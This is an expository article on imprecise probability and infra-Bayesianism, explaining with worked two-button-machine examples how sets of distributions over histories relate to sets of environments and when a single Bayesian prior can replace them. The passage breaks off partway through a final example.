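# Imprecise beliefs about histories and environments: when a set of probabilities can be replaced by an ordinary Bayesian prior

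## Histories, policies, environments and sets of probabilities

In textbook decision theory, an agent has one probability distribution over the things it is unsure of and picks the option with the highest expected utility. In the study of imprecise probability, a belief is instead a set of distributions, which can be larger where there is less evidence. Philosophers, statisticians and economists all have versions of this idea. A newer branch called infra-Bayesianism applies it to agents that learn by acting. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, this branch grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment.

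An agent that acts can have beliefs about the whole course of events, including its own actions, or about the environment, which is whatever responds to those actions. A single distribution over courses of events can be converted into a belief about the environment, with some loss. The same conversion sometimes fails for sets of distributions, and explaining why requires some formal definitions.

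### A machine with two buttons

Suppose an agent uses a machine with two buttons, A and B, and a light that shows green or red after each press. The presses are the agent's actions and the colours are its observations. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations, such as "A, green, B, red". There are 4 possible histories of one round and 16 of two rounds. A full history runs to the end of time, and infra-Bayesian writers often call it a "destiny", as *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* does.

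A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every finite history. One example is "press A first, press A again after a green light, switch to B after a red one". This policy is deterministic because the history fully determines the next press. An agent that wants to randomise can roll a die and treat the result as another observation, so assuming that all policies are deterministic loses little generality.

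An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after every finite history and action. Suppose button A shows green with probability 0.8, whatever came before. Button B shows green with probability 0.5, except straight after a red light, when it always shows green. This exception illustrates that an environment may depend on the past in any way, which matters for later results. A deterministic environment gives one definite observation each time. Over two rounds there are 4 × 16 = 64 deterministic environments, because there are 4 ways to assign lights to the two possible first presses and 16 ways to assign second lights to the four possible pairs of presses.

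A policy and an environment together produce a distribution over histories. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes this as a sampling recipe. The policy turns the history so far into an action, the environment draws an observation, both join the history, and the cycle repeats. For the policy and the machine just described, two rounds come out like this:

| History | Probability | Green lights |
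|---|---|---|
| A, green, A, green | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 2 |
| A, green, A, red | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1 |
| A, red, B, green | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 1 |
| A, red, B, red | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The other twelve histories have probability zero because the policy never produces them. For any environment μ and policy π, the probability of a history a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ is μ(o₁ | a₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × … if π prescribes every action in it, and 0 otherwise.

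Utility is a number assigned to a history. If it is the count of green lights, this policy has an expected utility of 1.64 over two rounds, compared with 1.6 for always pressing A. For an endless history, one usually gives later rounds smaller and smaller weights so that the sum stays finite.

### Beliefs with and without a slot for the choice

A belief about what will happen is a distribution over histories. Someone who watches the machine and its user might give "A, green" probability 0.4, "A, red" 0.1, "B, green" 0.25 and "B, red" 0.25. This is a complete forecast of the first round, but it includes a forecast of the user's own choice, with probability 0.5 for each button. To use it to choose a button, the user has to condition on each press, which gives green probability 0.8 given A and 0.5 given B. This works only if both presses have positive probability. A forecast of 0.8 for "A, green"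 and 0.2 for "A, red" gives pressing B probability zero, so it doesn't determine the probability of green given B.

A belief about what happens given a policy has a slot where the choice goes. It is a map that takes in a policy and returns a distribution over histories, and infra-Bayesian writers call such a map a belief function. (The name collides with an older use. In Dempster–Shafer theory, which Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, sets beside the set-based view, a belief function measures how far the evidence supports a proposition, and the support for a proposition and for its negation may add up to less than one.)

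Any environment defines such a map. So does a prior over environments, the single probability distribution that represents an ordinary Bayesian agent's beliefs. For each policy, its map gives the average of the distributions that the environments produce, weighted by the prior. Suppose button A shows green on each press with probability 1/3 in one environment and 2/3 in another, and the prior gives each environment weight 1/2. Two presses of A then yield two greens with probability ½ × 1/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 for two independent presses at even odds. Seeing one green raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 5/9. The presses are independent within each environment, so Bayesian learning here consists only of using the lights to update the probabilities of the two environments.

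Some maps from policies to distributions do not correspond to any environment. For example, a map could make the first light green only for policies that would press B in the second round. An environment's response can depend on actions already taken but not on the rest of the policy.

We can represent a belief as a single probability distribution over either histories or environments. We can also use a set of distributions over either, which makes four options. The case for using sets goes back to a puzzle about bets.

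### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in a ratio you don't know, and Urn II holds 50 of each. You bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns, winning $100 if you are right and nothing otherwise. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to bet on Urn II whether the colour was red or black.

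No single probability fits these answers. If p is your probability of red in Urn I, preferring Urn II for red requires p < 1/2, and preferring it for black requires p > 1/2. Ellsberg adds that showing people a small sample from Urn I, one red ball and one black, hardly changes these preferences.

A set fits easily. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one belief. For Urn I, let it contain every distribution with p between 0 and 1. The lower expectation of an option is the smallest expected utility that any member of the set gives to it:

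E̲(f) = min { E_p(f) : p in the set }.

If we treat dollars as utility, a bet on either color from Urn I has a lower expectation of 0, and a bet on either color from Urn II has a lower expectation of 50. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation, and it reproduces all four answers. It still does so with less than total ignorance about Urn I. If p can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on Urn I has a lower expectation of 40, which is still less than 50.

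Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance b of drawing a black ball lies between 0 and 2/3.

| Bet on | Expected value ($) | Lower expectation ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 100b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100(1 − b) | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

People commonly prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, as maximin again recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that a list of intervals leaves out part of the belief. This omission matters a good deal once beliefs concern histories. In the example, black and yellow each have a chance between 0 and 2/3. If both chances could be 0 at once, "black or yellow" would look worthless. But the two chances add up to 2/3 in every member of the credal set, a constraint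 that the intervals alone don't record.

Ellsberg called his evidence informal, although he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that agreed with it. He also reports that several people kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms, including L. J. Savage, who had proposed the axioms. Others, such as Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions later experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern is rarer than people assume, and a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think that people carry over a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it. The urn examples therefore don't prove that reasonable people have set-valued beliefs, but what follows requires only that a coherent pattern of choice exists which no single distribution can produce, and the examples do prove that.

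The economists' version of the rule has an axiomatic footing. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, worked out which patterns of preference look as if the agent were computing the lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of priors. The main change from the standard axioms is to independence, the requirement that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler demand it only when the third option pays the same in every state. The urns make it clear why. Flip a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or on black from Urn I, and the expected value is $50 whatever the urn contains. Mixing one worthless-looking bet with another has lifted the lower expectation from 0 to 50, because each covers the other's bad case, and a constant payment cannot do that. (Ellsberg had noticed this too. He framed his questions so that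 nobody was free to pick the colour by coin flip.)

Requiring the set to be convex makes no difference under maximin, because the expected utility of a mixture of two distributions is never below the lower of their two expected utilities. It does matter for other purposes, such as whether successive lights are independent. They are independent in both the 1/3 and 2/3 environments from above, but making a set of just these two convex adds mixtures in which they are dependent.

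### Other rules for choosing with a set

Statisticians call the maximin rule Γ-maximin, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) reads it as the best one can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the member of the set that hurts most. The same survey covers the main alternatives:

- Γ-maximax chooses the option with the highest best-case expectation.
- Maximality, which is Walley's rule, rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expectation under every member of the set.
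- Interval dominance rejects an option only if its best-case expectation is below the worst-case expectation of another.
- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, keeps every option that is best under at least one member.

In Ellsberg's comparison between the urns, the last three rules all allow either choice, so they permit the common answer but don't explain why people would insist on it. Ellsberg himself suggested something milder than maximin, that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates.

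A well-known problem with maximin is that an agent that judges bets one at a time can turn down a sure gain. In Adam Elga's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the agent is offered two bets in a row on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has a lower expectation of −10, so the agent refuses both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. An agent that chooses between whole policies avoids this problem, because "accept both" has a lower expectation of 5 and "refuse both" has 0. This is one reason to attach beliefs to policies rather than single actions, though it leaves open what the agent should do halfway through, after it has learned something.

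Most results about translating between histories and environments assume maximin. Maximin is convenient here because it gives each policy a single number, so we can compare two beliefs policy by policy. The results may not carry over unchanged to E-admissibility.

### Why use a set

Philosophers use sets of probabilities to represent beliefs based on weak evidence. If you have seen one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and have never seen a second coin tossed, a single distribution may well give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. With a set, the probabilities of heads can all be close to 0.5 for the first coin but range from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single distributions answer that these also reflect the difference in evidence, since seeing another toss would barely change the probability for the first coin but would change it a lot for the second. That is true,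 but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the first coin.

Levi's *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) is one origin of this view in philosophy, and Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is its counterpart in statistics. Levi distinguished indeterminate probabilities from mere unclarity about one's own beliefs. In a later passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he says that someone may refuse to name a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence supports none. Philosophers disagree about whether such refusal is ever required. Mahtani contrasts James Joyce, who holds that beliefs should be no sharper than the evidence requires, with writers who merely allow imprecision.

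The second reason for using sets of probabilities in infra-Bayesianism is the stronger one for agents that act. A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn the true environment only if its prior gives that environment nonzero probability. But the real environment may contain other agents and the hardware the agent runs on, so it can easily be too complex to appear in any prior the agent can hold. A set can include an environment that the agent could never write down. Suppose the agent knows only that button A on the machine shows green with probability at least 0.7 on every press, whatever the history. Its credal belief contains every environment that meets this condition, computable or not. Pressing A twice therefore guarantees an expected number of green lights of at least 1.4 in the true environment.

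The drawback of this guarantee is that the maximin policy never tries button B, even if B would have shown green every time. It avoids B because B always shows red in the worst environment of that set. How much an agent with such beliefs can learn and how it should update them are separate questions.

An agent may hold a set of distributions over full histories, or a set of environments, which assigns a set of distributions to each policy. Kosoy studies a small case of a set-valued belief that depends on the agent's choice, in which each action has its own credal set and an adversary picks the distribution from it. (Infra-Bayesian beliefs can also attach a guaranteed amount of utility to each member of a set, which makes the set one of affine measures.) The question is which set-valued beliefs over histories match a belief over environments, and which of those match a single prior. For Ellsberg's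 urns, whether a single prior matches depends on what "match" means. A single prior cannot reproduce the lower expectations, because it would have to value bets on red and black from Urn I at 0 each when the two values must add up to 100. If the prior only has to make the maximin choice one of the best available, giving red a probability of 1/2 is enough.

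## From one probability distribution over histories to a prior over environments

Suppose P is a distribution over histories of the two-button machine and its user. By the chain rule, the probability of a finite history is a product of two groups of factors:

P(a₁o₁…aₙoₙ) = [P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁o₁) × …] × [P(o₁ | a₁) × P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × …].

The left bracket gives the probabilities of the presses, and the right bracket gives the probabilities of the lights. In the earlier forecast, "A, green" had probability 0.4, which is 0.5 for pressing A times 0.8 for green given A. The right bracket has the form of an environment, since it gives a probability for the next observation after every finite history and action. To turn P into an environment, we therefore keep the right bracket and drop the left.

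Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this map "env". Their map in the other direction, "dual", combines an environment with any action probabilities, such as equal ones, to give a distribution over histories. Applying dual and then env therefore returns the original environment. If we start with a distribution over histories and apply env first, we can recover it only if we have kept its action probabilities. For example, a forecast of 0.72 for "A, green", 0.18 for "A, red" and 0.05 for each colour after B yields the same environment as the earlier forecast, and differs from it only in giving pressing A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

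### Every environment is a mixture of deterministic ones

A prior can trivially match an environment by putting all its weight on that environment. A theorem about games implies that there is always another prior with the same consequences that puts weight only on deterministic environments, so all the uncertainty is about which environment is the real one.

A player in a game can randomise by picking a complete plan at random before play starts (a mixed strategy) or by randomising separately at each decision (a behaviour strategy). Harold Kuhn compared the two in 1953. His theorem concerns games with perfect recall, in which players remember what they knew at their earlier moves and what they chose there. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) states it as follows: a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour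 strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability.

We can treat the machine as a player whose moves are the lights. An environment is then a behaviour strategy, a deterministic environment is a complete plan, and a prior over deterministic environments is a mixed strategy. The machine has perfect recall by definition, because an environment may depend on the whole history.

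The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* give formulas for both directions. To get from an environment to a prior, we give each deterministic environment a weight equal to the product of the probabilities of all the lights in its plan. For the first round of the machine, where A shows green with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5, the weights are:

| Light if A | Light if B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
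| green | green | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| green | red | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| red | green | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| red | red | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

A two-round plan has six lights. One such plan shows green if the first press is A and red if it is B, then green for A-A, green for A-B, red for B-A and green for B-B. Its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.032. If the light for B-B were red instead, the weight would be zero, because B always shows green straight after a red light.

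The weights give the right forecast because a policy meets only one light per round. To find the probability of "A, green, A, green", we add up the weights of all plans that show green for A and green again for A-A. The factors for the other four lights sum to one, which leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as before. In an endless interaction the product has infinitely many factors and a single plan usually has weight zero, so the prior assigns probabilities to sets of plans, such as all those that agree over the first ten rounds. (Robert Aumann wrote about mixed and behaviour strategies in infinite games in 1964.)

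In the other direction, Bayes' rule turns a prior over plans into a single environment. The probability of observation o after history h and action a is the weight of the plans that fit h and show o after a, divided by the weight of all plans that fit h. The same rule turns any prior over environments into a single environment. The earlier prior over two versions of button A becomes one environment in which the chance of green rises from 1/2 to 5/9 after a green light. This chance depends on the past in the mixture, though not in either version alone, which is why Kuhn's theorem needs perfect recall. Suppose a prior gives weight 1/2 to "green twice" and 1/2 to "red twice". A machine that forgot its first light and drew both lights at even odds would show two different colours half the time, an outcome that has probability 0 under this prior.

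Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, uses both forms to define an ideal agent that maximises its expected total reward. In one form, the agent's belief is a prior over deterministic functions from actions to observations. Hutter calls them chronological, because each observation depends only on actions up to that point. In the other form, the belief gives the probability of the observations conditional on the actions. An equation links the two:

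μ(o₁…oₙ | a₁…aₙ) = the sum of μ(q) over all functions q that turn a₁…aₙ into o₁…oₙ.

In the table above, the two functions that show green after A each have weight 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Hutter shows that the two forms recommend the same actions. With a prior over functions, the agent chooses a whole plan in advance, including a next action for each observation it might see. With conditional probabilities, it can wait for the observation before choosing. The best plan has the same expected reward either way, because a plan can set its reply to each observation independently of the others. Hutter proves this for one short case and says the general proof differs only in having messier notation. He adds that it makes no difference whether the world is really random or deterministic in a way the agent doesn't know.

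### Actions with probability zero

Factoring P requires every action to have positive probability, but an agent that knows its own policy gives probability zero to every action the policy rules out. Over two rounds, an environment specifies the light's probabilities at ten points, two for the possible first presses and eight for the two possible second presses after each of the four one-round histories. Suppose P comes from the policy "press A first, press A again after a green light, switch to B after a red one". Only three of the ten points then have positive probability. P doesn't determine the light's probabilities at the other seven, which the agent needs to judge whether another policy would be better.

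Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, therefore require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability after every history it considers possible. They acknowledge that this is slightly odd, because they also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter's env has a similar requirement. The distribution they care about most, a universal mixture of all predictors that a program can approximate from below, meets this requirement. These predictors are semimeasures, which means their probabilities for the next symbol may sum to less than one.

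Giving such actions a tiny positive probability defines the missing conditional probabilities, but their values may be wrong. In the cosmic ray problem, for example, the agent thinks it would press B only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so P(green | B) is the probability of green when a damaged agent presses B.

A history may also have probability zero because it contains a light that P rules out. These gaps are less serious. As long as every press has positive probability, no policy can reach such a history according to P, so we can fill the gap with any number without changing the forecast for any policy. The number we choose matters only if P is wrong about the light.

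### Different priors with the same consequences

Kuhn's formula gives one prior over deterministic environments, but others may fit equally well. Suppose both buttons show green with probability 1/2. Here are three priors that produce this environment for one round:

| Light if A, light if B | Independent lights | Copy or opposite | Same light for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
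| green, red | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| red, green | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| red, red | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the third column, let green stand for A and red for B. The machine then copies the action with probability 1/2 and does the opposite with probability 1/2. Whichever button you press, green has probability 1/2. More generally, for any t between 0 and 1/2, we can give "green, green" and "red, red" weight t each and the other two plans weight 1/2 − t each.

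These priors differ on what would have happened if you had pressed the other button. Suppose you press A and see green. B would certainly have shown red if the machine was copying or reversing the action, and certainly green if the light was the same for both buttons. If the lights were independent, red and green were equally likely. No experiment can settle this, because you can press only one button in a round. Any given policy also has the same expected utility under all of these priors, since utility depends only on the history that actually happens.

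Over several rounds, the equivalence holds only if the machine chooses at random again in each round whether to copy or do the opposite. A machine that chose once and kept to the result would be a different environment, because a single press would reveal which rule it follows, and you could then choose the colour of every later light.

### Conditioning and intervening

The numbers that env produces can be well defined and still mislead the agent. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In a distribution P that describes the expert, "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" each have probability 1/2, and every other outcome has probability 0. Factoring P gives an environment in which whichever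 box the agent opens contains the prize. But an agent that doesn't know where the prize is will find a frog half the time.

The location of the prize is a hidden state s that drives both the expert's action and the observation. Everitt and colleagues write down two ways to predict the observation:

- Conditioning: P(o | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × P(o | s, a)
- Intervening: P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(o | s, a)

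The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that something outside the model sets the action, so the action carries no information about s. In the box example, conditioning on opening box 1 raises the probability that the prize is there from 1/2 to 1, so the predicted probability of a prize is 1. Intervening to open box 1 leaves both probabilities at 1/2.

Factoring P always gives the conditional version, but P alone doesn't determine whether that version is right. Suppose both boxes held prizes and the expert opened one at random. P would be the same, and "any box you open contains the prize" would be true. Everitt and colleagues point out that any model with several hidden states has a counterpart with one hidden state that gives actions and observations the same probabilities, but in which conditioning and intervening are equivalent. Choosing between the two models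 requires causal assumptions that a distribution over histories doesn't contain.

The error can build up over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The model describes an expert who pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent imitates this expert without knowing which arm is best. Each method was run for three trials of twenty rounds. The agent settled on a bad arm in two of the three trials with conditioning, but ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three with intervening.

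Six short runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains their results. Each arm starts with probability 0.2 of being the best. If the agent pulls arm 3 and conditions on having done so, the probability for arm 3 rises to 0.6 before it sees any reward. If the arm then gives no reward, the probability falls only to 1/3, still above the initial 0.2. An agent that treats its pull as an intervention ends up at about 0.08 after the same unrewarded pull.

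The hidden state doesn't have to be a physical object. Suppose that with probability 1/2 the user presses A 90% of the time and A shows green 90% of the time, and otherwise both probabilities are 10%. If we factor the mixture of the two distributions over histories, green has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 given A. If we factor each distribution first and then mix the environments, green has probability 0.5 given A. Wyeth and Hutter describe the same discrepancy in the universal mixture, where the actions shift the weights of the component predictors. The two procedures agree when beliefs about the agent and the environment are independent.

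Wyeth and Hutter also show that factoring the universal mixture can prevent learning even in the "copy the action" environment. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the factored mixture gives to the correct observations tends to zero. Under a universal mixture of environments, that probability always stays above some positive number. But an adversary picks the bad sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether their agent would ever produce it.

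In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) deliberately design agents that treat their own actions as evidence, using a single distribution over actions and observations. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy does better for itself by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, an agent that conditions on its own choice correctly expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

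Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A transparent box always contains $1,000. Everitt and colleagues give the opaque box a prior probability of 1/2 of being full. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the two methods value the options as follows:

| Choice | Conditioning | Intervening |
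|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Everitt and colleagues judge that conditioning gives the better result here, but they also describe a case where it does worse. A parasite makes its hosts more likely to pet kittens. An agent that conditions refuses to pet a kitten because petting would be evidence of infection, so it misses the pleasure without becoming any healthier.

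The disagreement depends largely on whether the correlation in P still holds when the agent itself makes the choice. In the example with the prize and the frog, the correlation came from the expert's knowledge, which the agent lacks. The correlation between the two copies comes from the program they share, which still produces the agent's choice.

Conditioning and intervening agree if the agent can observe the hidden state. According to *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013), they also agree if the actions follow deterministically from a unique policy, because an action that was already certain carries no information. But every other action then has probability zero, so P does not determine what it would lead to.

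### When a belief function comes from an environment

A belief function gives a separate distribution P_π for each policy π, so the agent doesn't need to condition on its actions. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers already work this way, using an action as an index that selects a distribution. But only some belief functions come from an environment. If each P_π gives positive probability only to histories that π can produce, the belief function comes from an environment exactly when each finite history has the same probability under every policy that can produce it.

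Every environment passes this test, because the probability it gives to a history that a policy can produce doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. For the converse, we can build the environment as follows:

1. For each finite history h, let m(h) be the probability that h has under any policy that can produce it. The test guarantees that all such policies agree.
2. For any action a, take a policy that can produce h and then takes a. Some observation must follow, so the values of m(hao), summed over the observations o, equal m(h).
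3. Let μ(o | h, a) = m(hao) / m(h) wherever m(h) is positive, and choose any probabilities elsewhere.
4. Multiply these ratios along a history. Everything cancels except m of the whole history, which is its probability under P_π.

The second step gives Hutter's chronological condition, that the sum over the last observation doesn't depend on the last action. Any prior over environments also passes the test, because the policies agree within each environment and therefore agree on average.

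The earlier map fails because it made the first light green only for policies that would press B in the second round. "Always press A" and "press A, then B" are both compatible with the history "A, green", since both start with A, but that history has probability 0 under the first policy and 1 under the second.

Newcomb's problem passes, perhaps surprisingly. You see what was in the opaque box only after choosing, so policies that choose differently never produce the same history. An environment can make the box turn out full with probability 0.99 if you take it alone and 0.01 if you take both. But if both boxes are transparent and you look before you choose, the policies "take one box whatever I see" and "take both whatever I see" produce the history "look, full" with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 respectively, which is impossible in any environment.

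A belief function can also fail because of how we derive it from P. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between conditioning on the next action and conditioning on the whole future policy. Suppose the first press is A, the first light is green with probability 1/2, and the user then presses A with probability 0.9 after green and 0.1 after red. If we condition on all the presses matching "always press A", the first light is green with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. For "press A, then B", it is 0.1. The probability of "A, green" differs between the two policies, so this belief function fails the test. Env, which conditions one step at a time, gives 1/2 for both.

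### Are the two kinds of belief equivalent?

This question came up in an exchange about an article by Appel on the forms that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can take. A newsletter summary of the article claimed that, for ordinary Bayesians, a belief over histories is equivalent to a belief over environments, because one can construct a belief over environments that implies a given belief over histories. Appel objected that they are different types of object, since an environment gives a distribution over histories for each policy it could interact with, while a single distribution over histories does not take a policy as input. The summary's author agreed that the claim was a mistake.

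The construction in the summary works. We can factor P, use Kuhn's formula to turn the environment into a prior over deterministic environments, and recover P by combining that prior with P's action probabilities. But P includes those action probabilities and the environment does not, so Appel was right that the two beliefs are not equivalent. If P gives every finite history positive probability, it is equivalent to an environment together with action probabilities. Even then, the environment correctly predicts the results of the agent's own choices only if conditioning on those choices is the right way to treat them.

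Appel added that infra-Bayesianism offers another way to compare the two. An environment gives one distribution over histories for each policy, and together these distributions form a set. A belief over histories can also be a set of distributions, so both are then the same type of object.

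## Sets of environments and the beliefs they produce

Suppose you know that one of the machine's two buttons shows green with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, regardless of what happened before, but you have no idea which is which. Your belief is a set of two environments, X and Y. Button A has the 0.8 probability in X, and button B has it in Y.

Each policy produces one distribution over histories in X and another in Y. "Always press A", for example, gives two greens with probability 0.64 in X and 0.04 in Y. The policy's credal set is the closed convex hull of these distributions, which means all their mixtures and, for an infinite set of environments, the limits of such mixtures as well. If X^π is the distribution that policy π produces in X, the credal set for π is

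Θ(π) = { w × X^π + (1 − w) × Y^π : 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 }.

Under "always press A", the probability of two greens can therefore be anything from 0.04 to 0.64. For each policy, the belief function Θ returns a credal set instead of a single distribution. Infra-Bayesian writers use the term "crisp causal law" for a belief function that comes from a set of environments in this way. "Crisp" means that the sets contain only ordinary probability distributions, and "causal" means that a policy affects events only through the actions it takes.

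Here are the expected numbers of green lights over two rounds for the policies that start with A:

| Policy | In X | In Y | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Press A, then B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Press A, stay after green, switch after red | 1.48 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Press A, switch after green, stay after red | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The policies that start with B have the same numbers with X and Y swapped. The maximin rule therefore recommends pressing each button once.

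### From the belief function back to environments

Now suppose we have only Θ and want to know whether any set of environments produces it. By Kuhn's theorem, every environment has the same consequences as some prior over deterministic environments, so we only need to look for a set of such priors. A policy π and a deterministic environment e produce a single full history, which we write as π·e. Drawing e from a prior q gives a distribution over histories, π·q.

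The search has three steps:

1. For each policy π, find every prior q for which π·q is in Θ(π).
2. Keep only the priors that step 1 finds for every policy.
3. Play each policy against all the priors that are left, and check that the resulting distributions are exactly the ones in Θ(π).

Appel defines a causal belief function as one that passes this test. In symbols, the condition is

Θ(π′) = push_π′ ( ⋂_π pull_π (Θ(π)) ) for every policy π′.

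Here "pull" is step 1, the intersection sign is step 2, and "push" is step 3.

We can try this on the first round of the example. Under Θ, green has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 after A, and also between 0.2 and 0.8 after B. One round has four deterministic environments, GG, GR, RG and RR, where the first letter is the light after A and the second is the light after B. For the policy that presses A, step 1 finds every prior in which the total weight of GG and GR is between 0.2 and 0.8. For the policy that presses B, it finds every prior in which the total weight of GG and RG is in that range. Step 2 keeps the priors that meet both conditions. Step 3 returns every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 for each button and nothing else, so Θ passes.

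Over a single round, every belief function that gives each action a nonempty credal set passes, because we can pick any distribution for A and any for B and combine them in a prior that makes the lights independent. A belief function can fail only when there are at least two rounds, because only then can two different policies produce some of the same events.

### Why the recovered set is the largest one

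Step 2 keeps some priors that were not in the original belief. In both X and Y, the probabilities of green for A and for B add up to 1, but step 2 also keeps a prior under which each button shows green with probability 0.2. Θ does not record that exactly one button is good, because you can press only one button in the first round.

The same thing happens over two rounds. Let Z be an environment in which the first button you press is the bad one, so Z behaves like Y if you start with A and like X if you start with B. Every policy starts with A or B, so its distribution in Z is already in its credal set. Z therefore passes steps 1 and 2, although it isn't a mixture of X and Y.

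In general, the recovered set contains every set of priors that produces Θ. If a set Q produces Θ, then each prior in Q gives a distribution in Θ(π) for every policy π, so step 1 finds it each time and step 2 keeps it. Since the recovered set contains Q, it produces everything in Θ(π), and step 1 ensures that it produces nothing else. The test therefore never rejects a belief function that comes from environments.

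Many smaller sets are equivalent to the largest one. Some of this redundancy comes from single priors, which can differ in what they predict the other button would have shown. Sets add another kind, because two sets can also link the probabilities for different actions differently. In one set, A and B might be good or bad together, while in another, exactly one of them is good. Both sets give the same range for A and the same range for B.

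Whether such a difference matters depends on which policies the agent has. Suppose the machine shows the result of a fair coin toss before the first press, and the agent presses A on heads and B on tails. If the only possibilities are X, Y and their mixtures, the first light is green with probability exactly 0.5, since the coin picks the good button half the time. In Z the probability would be 0.2. If the histories include the coin toss and the agent's policies include this one, Z fails step 1. The largest set therefore depends on the list of actions and observations, and adding a source of randomness can shrink it.

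### Policies that start the same way

If two policies prescribe the same actions for the first t rounds, every causal belief function gives them the same credal set over those rounds. This is because any deterministic environment receives the same actions from both policies and returns the same observations, so the first t rounds of history are identical. Averaging over a prior doesn't change this.

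The condition rules out beliefs in which a later choice affects an earlier observation. One example is the belief function we got by conditioning on the whole future policy, in which the first light is green with probability 0.9 under "always press A" and 0.1 under "press A, then B". Both policies press A first, so any prior must give green the same probability under both, and step 2 leaves an empty set.

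With wider credal sets, the failure can be less obvious. Suppose the first light is green with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 if the policy will press A again whatever happens, and between 0.1 and 0.6 otherwise. Step 2 keeps the priors that put this probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The recovered set isn't empty, but it gives both policies that same range, which matches neither of the original ranges. For "press A, then B", the lowest probability of green has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, so an agent that skipped step 3 and used the recovered set would be more optimistic than its own belief allows.

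For endless histories, *proofs theorem 5* shows that a causal belief function is continuous in the policy. This means that if two policies agree for long enough, their lower expectations are close, as long as utility depends little on the distant future. For example, suppose each green light is worth 0.9 times as much as one a round earlier, and we scale utility to lie between 0 and 1. Everything after round 50 is then worth at most 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, so the lower expectations of two policies that agree for 50 rounds differ by at most that much. With finitely many actions and observations, continuity also guarantees that some policy attains the highest lower expectation.

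### A belief that fails less visibly

With a single distribution for each policy, it was enough to check that each finite history has the same probability under every policy that can produce it. The belief function below passes the analogous check for sets but doesn't come from any set of environments.

Consider only policies that press A first, and let the first light be green with probability 1/2. In the second round, the probability of green depends on an unknown number s, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

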